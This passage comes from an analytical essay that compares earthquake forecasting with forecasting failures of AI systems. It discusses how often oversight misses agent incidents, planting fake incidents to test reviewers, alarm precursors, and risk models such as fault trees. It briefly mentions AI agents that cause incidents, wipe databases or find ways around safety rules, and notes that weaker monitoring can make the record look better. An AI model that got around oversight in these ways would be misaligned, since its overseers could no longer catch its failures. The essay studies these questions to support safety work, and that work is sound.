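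But this forecast covers only when capacity will run short. A serious incident could come next week or not until years after the limit is reached. If experts instead estimate the level at which unnoticed failures would cause a disaster, and put it at between 50 and 400 incidents, the window runs from 14 to 32 months. Even that range would be little more than a guess, because there is no record of past disasters to base it on.

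Companies also change their oversight in response to incidents, as Anthropic did several times between July and October. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. Suppose the company in the example adds an AI reviewer that reads every transcript and catches a random half of the incidents. A new kind of failure would happen at most twice, on average, before someone discovered it, however much work the agents did, so the predicted shortfall would never occur. If the reviewer instead always recognises half of the kinds of failure and never recognises the others, the original forecast still holds for those it misses. The company could not tell these two reviewers apart by their average detection rates.

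The incidents of 2026 also seem to have depended more on particular mistakes than on gradual overload. Someone accidentally connected a test to the internet, or wrote instructions that did not rule out submitting forms. More automated work creates more chances for such mistakes, which raises the hazard rate but does not indicate when the next one will happen. Worse monitoring can also reduce the number of incidents detected, making the record look better as oversight weakens.

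A company could avoid some of these problems by planting harmless fake incidents in its own transcripts. It would know when each one began, so it could measure how long reviewers took to find it, without waiting for a real failure. It could also count the ones reviewers missed. If reviewers found 40 of 50 planted incidents within a week, their detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 90%. Repeating this every month would show whether oversight was weakening, at least for the kinds of failure the company planted.

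## What separates the cases

Planted incidents would give a company a set of oversight failures with known starting dates, which it otherwise lacks. Forecasters have much more evidence of this kind in some of the nine cases than in others.

| Case | Stress measure | Threshold | Trigger | Comparable past events | Has anyone tested a precursor for false alarms? | Strongest statement the evidence allows |
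|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkfield earthquakes | Slip deficit | Vague: waits of 12 to 38 years | A slip too small to notice | 7 since 1857 | Barely: a top-level alarm in 1992 was false | A probability over decades |
| Southern San Andreas Fault | Simulated stress | 1.2–2.7 MPa on Mojave South | Unknown | 12 since 1100 | No | 23% chance of a large earthquake on Mojave South in 30 years |
| Next-day earthquake forecasts | None (recent earthquakes serve instead) | Unknown | An earlier earthquake | 597 in 11 years | Yes: about 14 in 15 foreshock alarms would be false | A probability for each day |
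| Copying ability in small models | Strength of a previous-token head | Event comes 825–1,125 steps after the alarm | None found | 30 runs with identical settings | Yes: the head alone gave false alarms in all 10 blocked runs with the trap language, but the alarm that combines it with early improvement at copying gave none in 33 blocked runs | A timing forecast |
| Frontier capabilities | Time horizon | Experts' guesses | A new model | 1 clear jump | No | A range of dates, if the trend holds |
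| Drones | Blade damage | 15–30% | A gust or hard manoeuvre | 247 flights, no crashes | Partly: healthy flights, but no alarm level | The drone has become less stable |
| AI agents | Progress through the task | Unknown | A mistake | 1,184 failed runs in one study | Yes: 82% of alarms correct, but no typical lead time | A failure rate for a class of tasks |
| Rare harmful outputs | None | None | An unlucky query | Up to 100,000 test queries per topic | No | Failures per million queries |
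| Human oversight | Share of work nobody reviews | Clear only for limits a company sets itself | A person's mistake | 4 serious cases in 481 million transcripts | No | A rate for one fixed test (9 of 43 runs) |

Neither a long record nor a good measure of stress is enough to predict when an event will happen. Researchers have examined more than a thousand failed agent runs and still can't forecast when a particular run will fail. Geologists know how fast stress builds on the San Andreas Fault better than anyone knows the equivalent for an AI system, yet they can't predict when the fault will next rupture.

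### Five conditions for a timing forecast

Loading has to be steady, meaning that stress keeps growing by the same rule until the event. Plate motion loads the San Andreas Fault almost steadily, but AI capability does not grow this way. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year more recently. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, but in November 2026 growth was still about tenfold a year. Epoch AI links the acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from earlier test scores.

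AI progress may also accelerate itself, unlike the buildup of stress on a fault. Mowshowitz reports METR's conclusion that AI probably causes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, six doublings take about 17 months, compared with 22 at a constant pace.

The forecaster must also know the threshold precisely enough that stress crosses the uncertain range in a small part of the total wait. Gning and Dohmatob's model of grokking meets this condition because they can calculate both the threshold and the growth of the reliable feature. The Mojave South segment does not, because stress there takes 83 years to cross the range of levels at which the segment broke before.

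For the timing of a failure to be predictable, random triggers must either have little effect or occur so often that the wait for one hardly matters. A chatbot that receives ten million risky queries a day meets this condition, since even a failure that occurs once in a million such queries will probably happen within hours. A damaged drone doesn't meet it, because the drone may lose control when 15% of a blade is gone or survive until 30% is gone, depending partly on the wind.

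An event's timing can be forecast from past waits only if the event has happened repeatedly under similar conditions. Howe's 30 training runs meet this condition. The jump in hacking ability with Claude Mythos Preview does not, because it is the only clear jump in its record. If n past waits and the next one all come from the same distribution, the chance that the next falls between the shortest and the longest is (n − 1)/(n + 1). That is 67% for the five waits between earthquakes at Parkfield before 1985 and 94% for 30 runs, and it takes 39 past waits to reach 95%.

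Past events also have to be similar to the one being forecast. *Earthquake Prediction* (2008) points out that how well an earthquake model fits the data depends largely on common patterns such as aftershocks, so a model can fit well without predicting large earthquakes. Similarly, thousands of minor agent errors may be a poor guide to a disaster.

Finally, if the forecast relies on a precursor, someone must have checked how often it appears when no event follows. Howe did this with blocked runs, but Karimpouli and colleagues could not, because all their records included a large earthquake. A well-tested precursor can make up for a vague threshold. Howe never worked out how strong a previous-token head must be for copying to begin, but did work out how long after the alarm copying usually begins.

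Copying in small models is the only case in the table that meets all five conditions, and only while the training settings stay similar.

These conditions apply to events that build up. If the hazard is constant, a window a tenth as long as the average wait has about a 10% chance of containing the event. A forecaster can do better only when the hazard jumps at a known time, as it does after a magnitude 7 earthquake or when a company opens a chatbot to millions of users.

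### Where the comparison with earthquakes fails

A fault keeps much the same structure from one earthquake to the next, but developers redesign AI systems every few months. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) finds that, in models of about a billion parameters, induction heads finished forming after 20 to 23 billion tokens on one training dataset and about 6 billion on another. A forecast based on one dataset would be off by a factor of more than three on the other. Tuning an alarm closely to one design can make this problem worse. In Howe's grokking experiments, the background features that kept false alarms low were the ones that failed when the training method changed.

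Redesign also makes hazard rates less reliable. The rate of hateful answers in ChatGPT, for example, more than tripled from one model to the next. A company can quickly remeasure the rate of a common failure after each release. But if a failure happens once a month, collecting the 16 or so events needed for even a rough estimate takes 16 months, and the company will probably have replaced the model by then.

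A forecast of an AI failure can also lead people to prevent it, whereas an earthquake forecast can save lives but can't stop the fault from slipping. If an AI company acts to prevent a failure forecast for March and none occurs, nobody can tell whether the forecast was right. Suppose an alarm goes off 20 times and would be correct 10 times, but operators prevent 8 of those 10 failures. The record shows only 2 failures after 20 alarms, so the alarm appears to be right 10% of the time instead of 50%. Developers can avoid this problem by letting some failures happen in a simulated copy of the system, where they do no harm.

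Such responses weaken dated forecasts more than hazard rates, because a company can state a rate for a given level of protection and measure it again after changing the protection.

Adversaries weaken both. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, give the example of an AI system that detects phishing emails. An attacker learns from the first 100 failed attempts before making the next, so a model that treats attempts as independent underestimates the risk. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is then 9.5%, but it rises to 46% if the attacker improves the odds by 3% after every failure.

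Attackers can also choose when to strike. Woo (2017) notes in *Quantitative Protocols for Decision-Making in Operational Earthquake Forecasting* that earthquakes, unlike terrorist attacks, are no more likely when many people are in danger. Suppose an AI failure has a 1% chance of happening this year and would cost $1 million at a quiet time or $10 million at a busy one, and that quiet and busy times are equally common. The hazard rate is the same whether the failure comes at random or an attacker waits for a busy time, but the expected loss is $55,000 in the first case and $100,000 in the second.

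A loaded fault will slip eventually, but an AI system may never acquire a given ability or fail in a given way. A forecast of when an AI event will happen therefore also needs an estimate of how likely it is to happen at all. If that likelihood is 70%, a time window with a 95% chance of containing the event, assuming it happens, has only about a 67% chance overall.

Other differences favour AI forecasters, who can repeat small training runs, deliberately block an ability and record every step. This helps them forecast both when abrupt failures will happen and how often. But the largest runs happen once, and outsiders see little of them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

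People also choose some of the triggers, such as a product launch or a model update. This makes it easier to predict the timing of failures those triggers cause, but not of failures that depend on something else.

The fast growth of AI time horizons also helps forecasters. At the present pace, a tenfold uncertainty about the dangerous time horizon adds only 12 months to the forecast window. On Mojave South, stress would take 150 years to cross a tenfold range, from 0.3 to 3 MPa. Forecasters of AI progress can also find out within months whether they were right, while those at Parkfield waited 19 years for one earthquake. Fast growth helps less when its pace is uncertain.

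### Acting on a rate without a date

A probability is often enough to decide whether to take precautions. Suppose an action costs C and would prevent a loss L that has probability p. Without the action, the expected loss is p × L, so the action pays when

p > C / L.

*GenCast* (2023), a paper on AI weather forecasting, uses this rule and credits it to work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977.

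Suppose a company's AI agents could wipe a customer database, which would cost the company $2 million. The table covers each precaution on its own.

| Precaution | Cost | Loss it would prevent | Pays if the chance exceeds | Actual chance | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate backups all year | $10,000 | $2 million | 0.5% | 3% | Yes |
| Engineers approve risky commands, ordinary week | $20,000 | $2 million | 1% | 0.06% | No |
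| The same, in the week after an incident | $20,000 | $2 million | 1% | 4% | Yes |
| Automatic shutdown when an alarm goes off | $5,000 | $1 million | 0.5% | 30% | Yes |

The backups are like a building code. According to *Earthquake Counting Method for Spatially Localized Probabilities* (2013), California's official forecast informs building codes and earthquake insurance. Neither requires predicting the date of an earthquake, because a building stands for decades and the protection is always there. The AI equivalents are standing safeguards, such as limits on what an agent can delete.

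Advice to watch an AI system more closely after an incident is like aftershock advice. *A decision-making approach for operational earthquake forecasting* notes that the chance of a severe earthquake is often below 1% a day even when the hazard is unusually high. Woo argues that evacuating a whole region would cost too much at such low probabilities, but that leaving a weak building can make sense for someone who can stay with friends. Azarbakht and Douglas (2022), in *Decision support system for community earthquake drills*, likewise find in a hypothetical case that modest precautions are worthwhile when the hazard is raised.

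An AI incident can raise the chance of another if its cause remains or if other people copy it. If the weekly chance in the example falls from 4% to 2%, 1.3% and then 1%, closer monitoring brings a net benefit in the first three weeks and none in the fourth. Companies would need records of their own incidents to know how fast the chance actually falls.

Automatic shutdown is like earthquake early warning. Woo explains that an early warning is much less uncertain than a forecast because the earthquake has already begun, but that a computer must decide because people have no time to review the decision. In the example, the shutdown prevents only half the loss because the agent has already deleted some data.

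### When the probability is uncertain

Using the rule in this way means taking the probability at face value, as *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) puts it. Woo warns that both p and L/C could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction during an earthquake crisis. Woo therefore calculates

R = p × L / C

and asks how confident a decision-maker can be that R is really above 1. Woo's guideline is 60% confidence for an estimated R between 1 and 2, 70% between 2 and 5, 80% between 5 and 10, and 90% above 10. In the database example, R is 6 for the backups, 4 for the closer watch after an incident and 60 for the shutdown. These guidelines look cautious, since the error sizes Woo assumes imply about 90% confidence when R is 4.

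Repeated false alarms may also lead people to ignore warnings. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith let q be the share of people who follow a warning. A warning then changes the expected cost from p × L to q × C + (1 − q) × p × L, a saving of q × (p × L − C). The saving is positive whenever p exceeds C/L, so a constant q doesn't change the rule. If frequent false alarms reduce q, it makes sense to warn only at a higher probability, so that people still respond to the most serious warnings.

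An alarm can beat chance and still rarely change what anyone should do. *Statistical tests for evaluating an earthquake prediction method* (2018) suggests that many earthquake prediction schemes would be statistically significant but economically useless. *The occupation of a box as a toy model* scores an alarm for Parkfield by adding the fraction of time it is on to the fraction of earthquakes it misses. Lower scores are better, and alarms at random times score 1 on average.

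Suppose a fault breaks once a century, and an alarm is on 10% of the time but catches 30% of the earthquakes. The alarm's score is 0.8, which is better than chance. The chance of an earthquake is 3% in a year with an alarm and 0.8% in a year without one. A precaution with a C/L of 5% isn't worth taking even during an alarm, while one with a C/L of 0.5% is worth taking even without an alarm. The alarm changes the decision only for precautions with a C/L between 0.8% and 3%.

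### How other industries estimate rates

Touzet and colleagues define risk modelling as building scenarios that lead from a hazard to harm and then estimating how likely and severe each one is. They review five industries that do some version of this, and none of the methods they describe gives a date for an accident.

The nuclear industry first did this on a large scale in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Analysts draw event trees, which branch forward from an initial event such as a broken pipe, and fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to its possible causes. They take the probabilities from historical records, tests of components and expert judgement.

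A company could do the same for the database. Suppose its agents mistakenly issue ten destructive commands a year, a filter misses 1% of them, and the backup fails 5% of the time. The expected rate of permanent loss is 10 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.005 a year, or once in 200 years. But if the same fault often disables both protections, and the backup fails in half of the cases the filter misses, the rate is once in 20 years. Touzet and colleagues therefore recommend methods that model such dependencies instead of multiplying probabilities as if the failures were independent.

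AI companies have much less historical data than nuclear operators. Touzet and colleagues suggest asking several experts, using a procedure that limits bias, and updating the answer as evidence arrives. In one study they describe, researchers showed cybersecurity experts increasingly difficult tasks that a language model could solve, then asked how likely an attacker with such a model would be to complete one step of an attack.

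Suppose experts expect a failure in 1% of runs and give that estimate as much weight as 100 test runs with one failure. After 400 real runs without a failure, the estimate becomes one in 500, or 0.2%. If one of the 400 runs fails, it becomes two in 500, or 0.4%. The experts' opinion matters less as the number of real runs grows.

Cybersecurity has some of the same problems as AI, because many companies don't disclose breaches and attackers adapt to new defences. Insurers still want losses estimated in money, so analysts often run thousands of simulations with uncertain inputs. Touzet and colleagues warn that some of these models understate the worst losses by assuming that different risks are independent. Banks estimate the loss they should exceed on only, say, 5% of days, and the average loss on those days.

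All five industries also use tests that don't depend on probabilities. An aircraft must be able to climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens. Banks must show they could survive a severe recession. The US Navy's submarine safety programme requires evidence such as measurements and test results for certification. It doesn't accept probability estimates, because nobody can verify them.

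Touzet and colleagues want similar guarantees for the most severe AI risks but acknowledge that developers can't yet provide them. Nuclear engineers can test a reactor design against a fixed list of accidents, but general-purpose AI systems have too many uses for a complete list. These systems can also find ways around safety rules, and they pose some risks that nobody can safely test in full. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can identify most failures in advance. A rate calculated from a list of AI failures therefore leaves out the ones that nobody thought of.
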